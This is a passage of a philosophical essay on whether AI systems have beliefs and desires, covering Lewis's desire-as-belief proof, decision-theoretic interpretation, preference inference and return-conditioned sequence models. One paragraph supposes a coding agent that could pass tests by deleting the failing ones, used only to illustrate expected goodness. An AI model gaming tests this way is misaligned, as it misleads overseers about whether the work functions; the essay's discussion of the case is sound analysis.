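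Lederman and Mahowald's own solution is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these states explain its behaviour well. They stress that this is a modest standard, which spiders and fish may also meet. Their argument therefore gives some evidence that language models have intentions, but only for people who think that the new names refer and that referring requires an intention.

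### What the analyses of direction of fit imply

The table applies the main analyses of direction of fit to a base model.

| Analysis | World-to-mind state during training? | World-to-mind state during generation? |
|---|---|---|
| Norms (Platts, Searle, Moltmann) | No. When the estimate and the text differ, the estimate is at fault. | No. If the sampler draws an unlikely token, the text is not at fault. |
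| Reasons (Zangwill, Gregory) | No. An estimate gives the model no reason to change the text. | No, unless the model has reasons of its own as well as its characters' reasons. |
| Dispositions (Smith) | No. Text that contradicts an estimate leads to a change in the estimate. | Unclear. The sampler makes the text follow the estimates, but inserted text still changes them. A state that persisted and brought the text back would count. |
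| Second-order intentions (Humberstone) | No. Nothing suggests that the model has intentions about its own states. | No, for the same reason. Coining a name would show at most an intention about the name. |
| Selected function (Millikan) | No. Pretraining kept the weights that made the estimates match the text. | Not in the network alone, which has the same history. Perhaps in the network and sampler together, if developers selected them for the text they produce. |
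| Inference (Archer) | No. The model uses its states as premises about text and writers. | No. "She wants the tests to pass" is still a premise about a character, as it would be in a fantasy. |

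## Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

A system whose states only describe the world could still have desires if desiring something were just believing it to be good. David Lewis gave a mathematical argument that a rational agent's desires and beliefs cannot be related in this way.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1988) starts with a department that must hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is your friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that your belief moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold", and that you acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate. Like the informal arguments about besires, this one ends in a stalemate, because the anti-Humean can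 say that the cold desire is the belief. Lewis therefore works out what would follow if it were.

### Jeffrey's rule and Lewis's thesis

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, $C(A)$ is a rational agent's credence in a proposition $A$, and $V(A)$ is the value she places on its being true. If exactly one of the possibilities $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ is true, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A \wedge E_i)\,C(E_i \mid A)$$

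So the value of $A$ is an average over the ways in which $A$ might be true, weighted by how likely each is given $A$. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, imagine two boxes, one of which is yours. We can call them red and blue. The red box contains $100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if tails. The blue box contains $80. If each dollar is worth 0.01, learning that you have the red box has a value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, and learning that you have the blue one has a value of 0.8. You should therefore hope for the blue box, even if the coin landed heads.

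The rule links the values of general propositions to credences, but the agent can still place any value on a completely specific possibility. In that sense, any values can go with any credences on the Humean picture. Two rational people could agree about how likely everything is, yet one could want Meane hired and the other Neiss.

Lewis's anti-Humean denies this. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, for every proposition $A$ there is a proposition $Å$, "$A$ is good", such that for every rational agent

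$$V(A) = C(Å)$$

The equation makes sense only if values, like credences, lie between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the thesis also requires $Å$ to be the same proposition for all agents, whatever they believe or want.

### Lewis's proof

The 1988 proof allowed for evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, and the algebra was complicated. The sequel, *Desire as belief II*, which Lewis first published in 1996, has a simpler proof:

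1. By the thesis, $V(A) = C(Å)$.
2. Suppose the agent learns $A$. Her new credence in $Å$ is her old credence in $Å$ given $A$. The thesis must still hold, so the value of $A$ is now $C(Å \mid A)$.
3. Learning $A$ does not change the value of $A$, because Jeffrey's rule already calculates that value on the supposition that $A$ is true. This assumption has the name Invariance.
4. Therefore $C(Å) = C(Å \mid A)$.

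So the agent must never treat the truth of $A$ as evidence for or against its being good. She might satisfy this condition at one moment, but ordinary learning can break it. Suppose an outsider has these credences about the department's decision:

| | Hiring Meane would be good | Hiring Meane would not be good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meane gets the job | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Meane does not get the job | 0.2 | 0.2 |

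Her credence that hiring Meane would be good is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Given that Meane gets the job, that credence is 0.3/0.6, also 0.5. So on the thesis, the value of Meane's getting the job is 0.5.

A reliable friend who knows the outcome tells her, "If they turned Meane down, they missed a good appointment." Suppose she learns only that the bottom right-hand possibility is false. Her other three credences add up to 0.8, so she divides each by 0.8 and gets 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Her credence that hiring Meane would be good rises to 0.625, but her credence that it would be good given that Meane gets the job is still 0.5. The value of Meane's getting the job also stays at 0.5, because the remark has not changed the relative likelihood of the ways it could happen. Her desire and her belief no longer match, although she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

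Hájek and Pettit note that requiring the two to be only nearly equal would not help. If the top two credences had been 0.05 each and the bottom two 0.45 each, the same remark would have raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.91 and left the value at 0.5.

The mismatch arises whenever the agent gives any credence to the possibility that something is neither good nor true. Russell and Hawthorne conclude that, apart from some extreme cases, the thesis can hold only for agents who are certain that whatever is not good is true. They call this the Pessimistic Conclusion.

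### Does any anti-Humean hold the thesis?

Ruth Weintraub objected in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would endorse Lewis's formulation. Daskal's *Absolute value as belief* (2010) agrees and argues that the poor formulation undermines Lewis's case.

One objection to the thesis that a desire is a belief about what is good is that it confuses how likely something is to be good with how good it would be. Russell and Hawthorne describe a box that probably contains something mildly welcome, such as a pair of socks, but might contain a deadly python. You can be fairly sure that getting the box would be good and still not want it.

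Stefánsson and Bradley make a similar point with a rescue example in the 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016). Your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and will both drown unless someone helps. If you are 95 per cent certain that it would be good for Ann to be saved, the thesis gives her rescue a value of 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, so you would need a credence of 1.9 that saving both would be good, but no credence can be higher than 1.

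An obvious repair is to allow degrees of goodness and equate the value of $A$ with the average degree to which the agent believes $A$ to be good. This deals with the python and the rescue, but not Lewis's proof. The hiring case is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1, and the friend's remark causes the same mismatch.

Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, suspects that the proof shows too much, because nothing in it depends on what "good" means. If it works, rationality cannot require an egoist to want what she believes is best for herself, or a follower of decision theory to want what she believes has the highest expected utility. The proof would also count against Humeans, since they can accept that a rational person wants whatever she believes will serve her own concerns. Piller's argument is a good reason to look for a mistake in the proof, but it does not show where the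 mistake is.

### Letting "good" vary with the agent

The proof assumes that "hiring Meane would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the friend's remark. Hájek and Pettit think an anti-Humean can deny this. If "good" means roughly "something I approve of", what the sentence expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. After the remark, it may express a new proposition, in which the outsider's credence is again 0.5. Hájek and Pettit find the same flexibility in theories of right action. If the right action is the one that produces the most good by the agent's own estimate, what counts as right changes when her credences change.

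Lewis foresaw this reply and called it "too easy". If we may pick a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the required credence, but nothing makes it the proposition that hiring Meane is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories give independent grounds for choosing the proposition.

Disagreement also poses a problem. If one voter calls hiring Meane good and another denies it, each would only be reporting their own attitude, and both could be right. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds work alike, so they take a difference in approval as a sign that somebody has missed something. This explains why the two voters would go on arguing, but not why they seem to contradict each other.

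The reply keeps the equation but gives up much of what made it anti-Humean, because a belief that one approves of something is a belief about one's own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit themselves allow that such a link may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view, since they read him as separating desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire.

### Does learning that something is true change its value?

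Lewis defended Invariance by considering completely specific possibilities. Each one includes a hypothesis about what is good, and anyone evaluating the possibility must judge it by that hypothesis. Lewis's example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain. He must rate this world highly, even though he gives it hardly any credence.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply to Lewis's claim with the example of an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres. He prefers standards of athletic merit that favour high jumpers. If he learned that he was going to run a fast 100 metres, he might prefer standards that favour sprinters. The example does not quite refute Lewis's claim, because the athlete could change his view of the standards and still rank each complete combination of standard and results exactly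 as before.

Their main argument is better. They separate factual propositions, such as "Meane gets the job", from evaluative ones, such as "hiring Meane would be good". If an agent treats the two as independent and learns only facts, the thesis and Invariance are consistent. In the hiring example, the conflict came from a remark that mixed fact and value. Learning only that Meane got the job would have left all the relevant numbers at 0.5.

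But people often treat facts as evidence of value. For example, a sensible department's choice of Meane is some evidence that Meane was a good choice. Bradley and List accept this, and say it is unsurprising in such cases if learning $A$ changes how good $A$ seems. They think an anti-Humean who allows such correlations between facts and value should keep the thesis and give up Invariance.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance altogether, because learning $A$ changes the value of $A$. Jeffrey's $V(A)$ is usually understood as measuring how welcome the news of $A$ would be. Before Sydney goes to the shop, it would be good news that she will have a beer. Once she has one, being told so is no longer news, and the value of the proposition falls to the neutral level that Jeffrey assigns to a tautology.

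This interpretation has an awkward result for the thesis. If Sydney's credence that having a beer is good must match the value of the news, that credence must also fall to the neutral level as soon as she gets one. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that only the numerical scale has shifted, and her ranking of possible worlds from worse to better can stay the same. That is reasonable for a measure of news, but a belief that moves with the scale is closer to "this is better than what I already expected" than to the belief that a beer is good.

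### Measuring desire by what an action causes

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer the anti-Humean three replies to the proof. The first is that it applies only to hyper-idealised agents, and the second is that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism at all. The third is to replace Jeffrey's rule with a causal version of decision theory.

Suppose a woman usually takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad. A walk with the umbrella is worth 0.4 to her in rain and 0.8 in dry weather. She gives rain a probability of 0.5, but 0.9 given that she takes the umbrella. Jeffrey's rule gives taking it a value of $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. Since umbrellas do not cause rain, the causal version uses the probability of 0.5 and gives 0.6. If she now learns that she will take the umbrella, her probability of rain rises to 0.9 and the causal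 value drops to 0.44, while Jeffrey's value stays the same. The causal measure therefore violates Invariance, so Lewis's proof does not apply to it without changes.

*Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) shows that the proof still works for some agents. Suppose the woman already knows everything relevant that her action cannot affect, including the weather. She then learns nothing new from taking the umbrella, so the two measures agree and the proof applies. This is a problem for the thesis because it was supposed to hold for every rational agent, including well-informed ones.

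Williams finds one causal version that does escape. It interprets "$A$ is good" as "if $A$ were true, something good would happen", and weights outcomes by credences in such conditionals. He rejects it because of a game with the devil, in which you can either take one sweet for certain or have a coin flipped a very large number of times. If every flip lands heads you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. On some theories of conditionals, you can be certain that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. This version of decision theory then gives hell no weight, so it ranks playing above taking the one sweet. Someone could reject those theories of conditionals instead, but Williams expects similar results whenever the weights differ from the known chances.

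### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives up Lewis's equation and argues that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. If $G_i$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot C(G_i \mid A)$$

Unlike the repair with degrees of goodness, this formula uses only credences *given* $A$. In the hiring case, suppose the world is good to degree 1 if Meane's appointment is good and to degree 0 if it is not. The value of the appointment is then 0.5 both before and after the friend's remark. Stefánsson and Bradley show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's rule once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. They add that if learning $A$ makes $A$'s value neutral, the sorting must change as the agent learns.

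It is tempting to turn the conditional credence back into a simple belief that $A$ is good. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the thesis requires this. Let $H$ be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that $H$ should be true, so by the thesis $H$ has a value of 1 and its negation a value of 0. From Jeffrey's rule Campbell derives $V(A) = C(H \mid A)$, and hence

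$$C(Å) = C(H \mid A)$$

On this account, Lewis was wrong to assign credences as if "$A$ is good" were independent of $A$. That sentence is a disguised conditional, and learning $A$ could never change the credence in it.

But the equation creates a new problem, which follows from Russell and Hawthorne's short argument about conditionals. Suppose the agent learns that no good state of affairs obtains. Her credence in $H$ given $A$ is now zero, so her credence that $A$ is good must be zero too. Nobody could then think both that it would have been good to hire Meane and that nothing good in fact happened. Campbell replies that arguments of this type are controversial and are not the argument Lewis gave. The thesis may therefore survive Lewis's argument, but his reply doesn't show that it survives this one.

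Lewis did not object to $V(A) = C(G \mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He set it aside because it gives all rational agents the same ultimate goal, which he thought was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. Campbell lets $H$ differ from one agent to the next, so a Humean could accept the formula and say that $H$ merely describes what each agent ultimately wants.

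Broome likewise thinks that both sides should accept expected goodness. The two sides differ over whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Even the modest thesis they should share may need restricting, since Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

An artificial agent that is unsure of its own reward fits Broome's formula well. Suppose a coding agent could make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. It has a credence of 0.3 that its reward depends only on passing tests, which would give the trick a reward of 1, and 0.7 that it depends on working software, which would give the trick 0. The trick's expected reward is therefore 0.3. If the agent reads something that lowers the first credence to 0.1, the expected reward falls to 0.1, so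 a change of belief alone has made the trick less attractive. Another agent could share these credences but be built to choose whatever has the lowest expected reward. An anti-Humean who identifies reward with goodness would have to call the second agent irrational, whereas a Humean could say that it just wants something else.

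## Does behaviour settle where belief ends and desire begins?

An agent that always chooses the option with the lowest expected reward could want high reward and be bad at getting it, or want low reward and be good at getting it. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, although they give the agent opposite desires. If behaviour always fits many pairs of beliefs and desires, the Humean division between the two may be a feature of how we describe an agent rather than of the agent itself.

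This possibility matters most to interpretationists, who have no further fact to appeal to when two ascriptions explain a system's behaviour equally well.

### Ascribing beliefs and desires together

Suppose Sydney sets off for the shop in the rain. She may want a beer badly and suspect that the shop is shut, or want one only mildly and be sure that it is open. Davidson (2004) explains in *Problems of Rationality* that a choice depends on two unknowns, which here are how much she wants the beer and how strongly she believes the shop is open. If we knew either one, her choices would reveal the other.

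Davidson borrows a solution from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It starts with an event that Sydney doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin:

1. Sydney prefers beer to tea. She chooses between "beer if heads, tea if tails" and "tea if heads, beer if tails". If she doesn't mind which she gets, she thinks heads and tails equally likely.
2. Let tea have a value of 0 and beer a value of 1, so that either gamble is worth 0.5. If she likes wine exactly as much as the gamble, wine is worth 0.5. If she likes cider exactly as much as a coin toss between wine and beer, cider is worth 0.75.
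3. She now considers "beer if the shop is open, tea if it is shut". If she likes this exactly as much as cider, her credence that the shop is open is 0.75.

The method works only if her preferences form a rational pattern. For example, if she prefers beer to wine and wine to tea, she must prefer beer to tea. Davidson thinks that no one can have beliefs and desires at all without some such pattern, because we could not make sense of someone whose choices lacked it.

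Davidson also points out that the experimenter offers these gambles in words and assumes that Sydney understands them the same way. Meaning is therefore a third unknown, alongside belief and desire. He proposes to work out all three from which sentences a person would prefer to be true. The same problem arises with a language model, which usually receives its options as text. If it picks option B, it may value B more, think B more likely to work, or have interpreted the description in an unexpected way.

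Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that we can predict what a system will do by treating it as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act on them. For example, a chess computer won't take your knight if it knows that it would lose a rook by doing so, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

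Davidson and Dennett disagree about what follows when two interpretations of a person both work. Davidson compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature as 32 degrees and 0 degrees. Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, thinks the differences can be more serious. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella differently. Each predicts her behaviour well over the long run and dismisses his failures as noise, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do next. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct, even when one of them wins an important bet on what she will do.

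Brown and Jones make different predictions, so more evidence might still favour one of them. A result in decision theory, however, provides rival descriptions that agree on every preference between events.

### Rotating probability and value

Nobody could actually offer some of Ramsey's gambles. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a bet in which fine weather tomorrow depends on a coin toss, which is impossible because coins don't control the weather. Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids the problem by having people rank only propositions, each of which keeps its actual probability. But these rankings leave more freedom in how we assign probabilities and values than Ramsey's gambles do.

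A diagram shows how much. Draw each event as an arrow from the origin, with its probability $P$ as the horizontal coordinate and $Q = P \times V$ as the vertical one, where $V$ is its value. The value is then the slope of the arrow, $Q/P$. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, Jeffrey's value rule makes the value of "$A$ or $B$" the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying this average by $P(A \vee B)$, which equals $P(A) + P(B)$, gives

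$$Q(A \vee B) = Q(A) + Q(B)$$

Both coordinates add, so the arrow for "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of the arrows for $A$ and $B$.

The agent prefers whichever event has the steeper arrow. Now rotate all the arrows anticlockwise through an angle $\theta$. The sums still hold, so the new coordinates obey the same rules, and the steeper of two arrows is still the steeper as long as neither reaches the vertical. The new value of an event is

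$$V' = \frac{V + \tan\theta}{1 - V\tan\theta}$$

which increases with $V$ as long as $V\tan\theta$ is less than 1. The rotation therefore changes the probabilities and the values but keeps every preference.

Suppose a traveller must take a left or a right path without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In left-world, the left path leads to a rich city and the right path to bandits. In right-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She gives each combination of path and world a probability of 0.25. (Jeffrey's theory gives probabilities to an agent's own actions too.)

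For the left path in left-world, both coordinates are 0.25. Rotating by 30 degrees changes them to $0.25\cos 30° - 0.25\sin 30° = 0.092$ and $0.25\sin 30° + 0.25\cos 30° = 0.342$, so the new value is 3.73. The four new horizontal coordinates add up to 0.866, and dividing each by this total makes them probabilities again.

| Path and world | Probability | Value | Rotated probability | Rotated value |
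|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left path, left-world | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left path, right-world | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, left-world | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right path, right-world | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

On the original description, the left path has a value of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. After the rotation, the values are 0.97 and 0.29. The traveller goes left in both cases, but for different reasons. Her choice is no evidence about which world she is in on the original description, but on the rotated one, the probability of right-world given that she goes left is 0.32/0.43, or about 0.75. She thinks she will probably end up in the swamp if she goes left, but she values the city so highly that she goes left anyway.

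New information about the world would not reveal the difference. If she learned that she was in right-world, she would take the right path under either description. Learning that an event is true only removes the arrows incompatible with it, and the rotation preserves the order of those that remain.

This freedom has limits. Here a rotation of 30 degrees works only if no event has a value above 1.73, because a steeper arrow would pass the vertical and get a negative probability. If events can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad for an agent, no rotation works, and her preferences fix her probabilities. Even when rotation is possible, it multiplies the probabilities of equally valuable events by the same factor, so it can't change which of them is more likely. Broome describes a way to test whether two such events are equally probable, which is to combine each with the same third event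 of a different value and see whether the agent is indifferent between the combinations. Behaviour therefore reveals a good deal about belief even in Jeffrey's theory.

### Conditional prospects and comparisons of confidence

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, removes the remaining freedom by adding conditional prospects to the ranking, such as the prospect that a trip to the seaside will be cancelled if it rains. If a proposition that is certain to be true has a value of 0, his rule for these prospects is

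$$V(\text{if } F \text{ then } G) = P(F)\,[V(F \wedge G) - V(F)]$$

This distinguishes the two descriptions of the traveller. One prospect is that she takes the right path if she is in right-world, which leaves open what she does otherwise. On the original description, this prospect has a value of $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0) = 0.25$, the same as taking the left path.

On the rotated description, a certain truth has a value of 0.58, so we subtract 0.58 from every value. Right-world still has a probability of 0.5, and its value is now 0. The conditional prospect is therefore worth $0.5 \times (1.51 - 0.58)$, or about 0.47, and the left path is worth $0.97 - 0.58 = 0.39$. She should prefer the conditional prospect if the rotated description is right, but be indifferent if the original is right.

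Bradley proves that, under certain conditions, rational preferences over conditional prospects fix a single probability function, and fix the values up to a choice of scale. One condition, which he grants is strong, is that some further circumstance could always cancel the difference in desirability between two prospects. He also notes that people's choices reflect their attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. An experimenter may therefore have to ask the traveller what she prefers, and would then face Davidson's problem of interpreting her answers.

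One could also ask which events the traveller is more confident will happen. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* treats confidence as a real psychological quantity that helps to explain preferences, not as something defined by them. If she considers a trip to the city and a trip to the swamp equally likely, then the original description fits her, not the rotated one.

Comparisons of confidence alone may not determine someone's exact credences. Someone who thinks rain more likely than dry weather could have any credence in rain above 0.5. But suppose she is indifferent between a prize worth 1 if it rains and a prize worth 3 if it stays dry. If she weighs value by probability, she must think rain three times as likely as dry weather, so her credence in rain is 0.75. The paper proves that preferences and comparisons of confidence can together fix a unique probability function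 even when the comparisons alone would not.

### From a good fit to a true description

These theorems assume that the agent is rational in the way the theory requires. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg object to using the theorems to say what beliefs and desires are. Such a theorem proves that we can represent someone as maximising expected utility, but we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller, which it isn't.

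They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes, imagined as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Suppose he acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences. The theorem will assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. It guarantees only that they are unique among descriptions on which he maximises expected utility.

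That assumption is doubtful as psychology. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who drive three miles for cheaper petrol and use up more in fuel than they save. Many people would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always rescue the theory by counting every impulse and habit as part of what a person values. But then utility is just what remains of preference after subtracting belief, and it explains little.

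Meacham and Weisberg's argument means that a uniqueness theorem can't establish the Humean division by itself. It doesn't show that the division is unreal. They suggest treating degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions that psychologists can investigate, which leaves room for real beliefs and desires.

Allowing for irrationality makes the ambiguity much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what someone would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

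$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. The observed policy also fits three extreme descriptions:

- The person has no goals, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

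Preferring simpler descriptions does not rule out the three extreme pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the extreme pairs contain hardly anything more. A realistic description also needs details about the person's flaws, including the size of their effects. In one study, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

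They conjecture that a realistic description is always more complex than the extreme ones, and argue for this partly from how much people disagree about what is rational. Their result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture. For any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour, we can reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it. The two changes cancel, as they do for the agent that seeks the lowest reward, and they add very little to the length of the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or wants its opposite but acts against that desire.

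More observations don't help either, because both descriptions fit the whole policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no evidence will ever change their relative probability, and the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. But the choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the person, because a helper with the wrong description might work against everything that person wants.

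Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. If a man searches his coat for his keys but misses the right pocket, everyone assumes that he wants the keys and has made a mistake. The result shows that this assumption goes beyond the behaviour, but not that it is arbitrary.

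### Evidence, accuracy and the inside of the machine

The assumptions needed to identify beliefs are fairly modest. Dennett recommends ascribing to a system the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. Suppose the traveller has read the records of a thousand earlier travellers who went left, half of whom were in each world. The original description gives her a credence of 0.5, which matches the records. The rotated one gives her a credence of 0.75 in right-world, which would have an average logarithmic error of 0.84 on those records, compared with 0.69 for a credence of 0.5. Unless something suggests that she disregards records, the original description is the better account of her beliefs.

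This reply relies on belief's mind-to-world direction of fit, since it involves expecting her credences to follow the evidence. It is less helpful for identifying desires. Even if we know what the man searching his coat believes about his pockets, we still have to assume that he is trying to find the keys and not to avoid them.

Theories based only on behaviour face a more general problem, which Chalmers recalls in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. Ned Block imagined a giant look-up table that lists a response to every possible input. It might behave exactly like a person, but it would have no beliefs. To exclude it, an interpretationist has to set requirements for the system's internal states as well as its behaviour.

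In his account of interpretation, Lewis imagined a man called Karl and asked how all the physical facts about him, not just his behaviour, determine his beliefs and desires. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a counterpart for AI systems. An interpreter could use a neural network's structure, weights, activations and history as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers can ask what information a state carries and what changes when they alter it. Chalmers notes that work of this kind has mostly looked for beliefs and knowledge, so it has revealed less about desires.

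If the traveller were a program with a stored table of probabilities, an engineer could look up whether the entry for the city was 0.25 or 0.11. She would also have to check that the program used the table to represent probabilities. She could give it new evidence and see whether the entries changed as probabilities should, then change an entry herself and watch the effect on the program's choices.

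Dennett would object to settling the question by looking inside. He accepts that a close examination of Ella's brain might predict a decision that Brown or Jones got wrong, but says that the examiner has then stopped interpreting her in terms of beliefs and desires. This is a reasonable defence of everyday interpretation, which has to work without access to anyone's brain, but it is less convincing for the two corridor robots. The same description in terms of beliefs and desires predicts both equally well until the prize moves, yet only the first robot keeps its routes and prizes in separate tables. That separation is a fact about how the robot works, whether or not anyone uses it to predict the next trip.

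## Does asking a sequence model for success give it a goal?

An engineer had to edit the first corridor robot's table of prizes to send it somewhere else. With some other systems, she would only have to type in a score. Researchers train these systems on whole records of behaviour, each labelled with the result it led to, so that a network learns to predict the next action from the label and everything that has happened so far. In use, they enter the result they want as the label, which now works as a request instead of a description, and the system carries out the actions it predicts.

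### Records labelled with their results

Ordinary reinforcement learning often uses actions to predict rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the reverse, in which a network takes reward as an input and learns which action goes with it. One input, which Schmidhuber named "desire", holds an amount of reward, and another holds the time allowed for getting it.

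Suppose a robot wanders for 1,000 steps and happens to collect 3 units of reward between steps 200 and 250. During training, the network receives what the robot sensed at step 200, a "desire" of 3 and a time of 50 steps. Training makes the network more likely to respond to those inputs with the action the robot took at step 200. The robot's behaviour is an example of how to get 3 units, even though it was not trying to get them. Every pair of times provides such an example, so one run yields about half a million. After training, someone sets "desire" to the amount of reward they want, and the robot takes the action the network outputs.

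*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The training records list, for every step, the total reward still to come, the state and the action. If the steps of a run earned 0, 2 and 1, the totals are 3, 3 and 1. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. In use, a person enters the starting state and a target total, such as 3, and the network outputs an action. If that action earns 2, a simple program lowers the target to 1 and adds the new target and state to the sequence. The network then outputs the next action.

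Chen and colleagues trained one such model only on random walks through a network of points, with a penalty for every step spent away from the goal. When they requested the highest possible return, it produced the shortest paths. Trained on records of simulated walking robots, the same kind of model averaged 74.7, where 100 is an expert's score. A standard method that learns action values from the same records scored 63.9, and copying the recorded actions without the return labels scored 46.4. The model usually did about as well as one that copied only the best portion of the records, which suggests that requesting a high return works largely by selecting that portion. The transformer seems to matter less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a small, simpler network given the same kind of target matched it on most walking tasks.

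In Schmidhuber's version for networks with memory, the current "desire" stays as the user set it, but the program rewrites earlier desires to match what happened. If someone requested 10 and the robot got 4, the history will show a request for 4. So the same input records what has already happened, like the detective's list, and specifies what should happen next, like the shopper's.

### When success was luck

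Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what such a model does with unlimited data. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the records take action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the requested score, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Asking a sequence model for a particular score makes an action more probable if it often led to that score, no matter how badly it turned out the rest of the time. The same wishful thinking made the agent take the risky option in control as inference.

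Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a game of three actions, each equally common in the records. The first always scores 1. The second scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its large losses. The third is a gamble that never scores exactly 1. Of the records with a score of 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A model with a target of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the first action would score 1 every time. More data would only make it copy these proportions more exactly. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, going from 5 per cent of the records to all 5 million frames did not improve the model.

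Sometimes a different target helps. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. With a target of 1, the model always chooses the second action and averages 0.1, but with a target of 0.9 it chooses the first. In another example, no target makes the model reliably choose the better action. One action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 10 per cent of the records, and the other succeeds 10 per cent of the time and appears in the rest. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successful records, so a model given success as its target chooses each half the time and succeeds only half the time.

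That is still far better than the records, which succeed 18 per cent of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successful records never lowers the success rate when success is a matter of yes or no. In a single choice like this one, the relative gain is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the actions' success rates}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.18}\right)^2 = 1.78$$

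which takes 18 per cent to 50. The gain is tiny when the actions are nearly equal. With two levers that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, the success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent, only a hundredth of the possible improvement. As Russo puts it, the new policy imitates the successful actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

Russo's theorem also helps to explain the gambling game. The result is exactly 1 in half of the recorded games and in five out of six of the model's games, so the model did improve at reaching the target. It loses money because the target doesn't account for how bad the other results are. Russo warns that this can happen whenever people define success as reaching a certain score.

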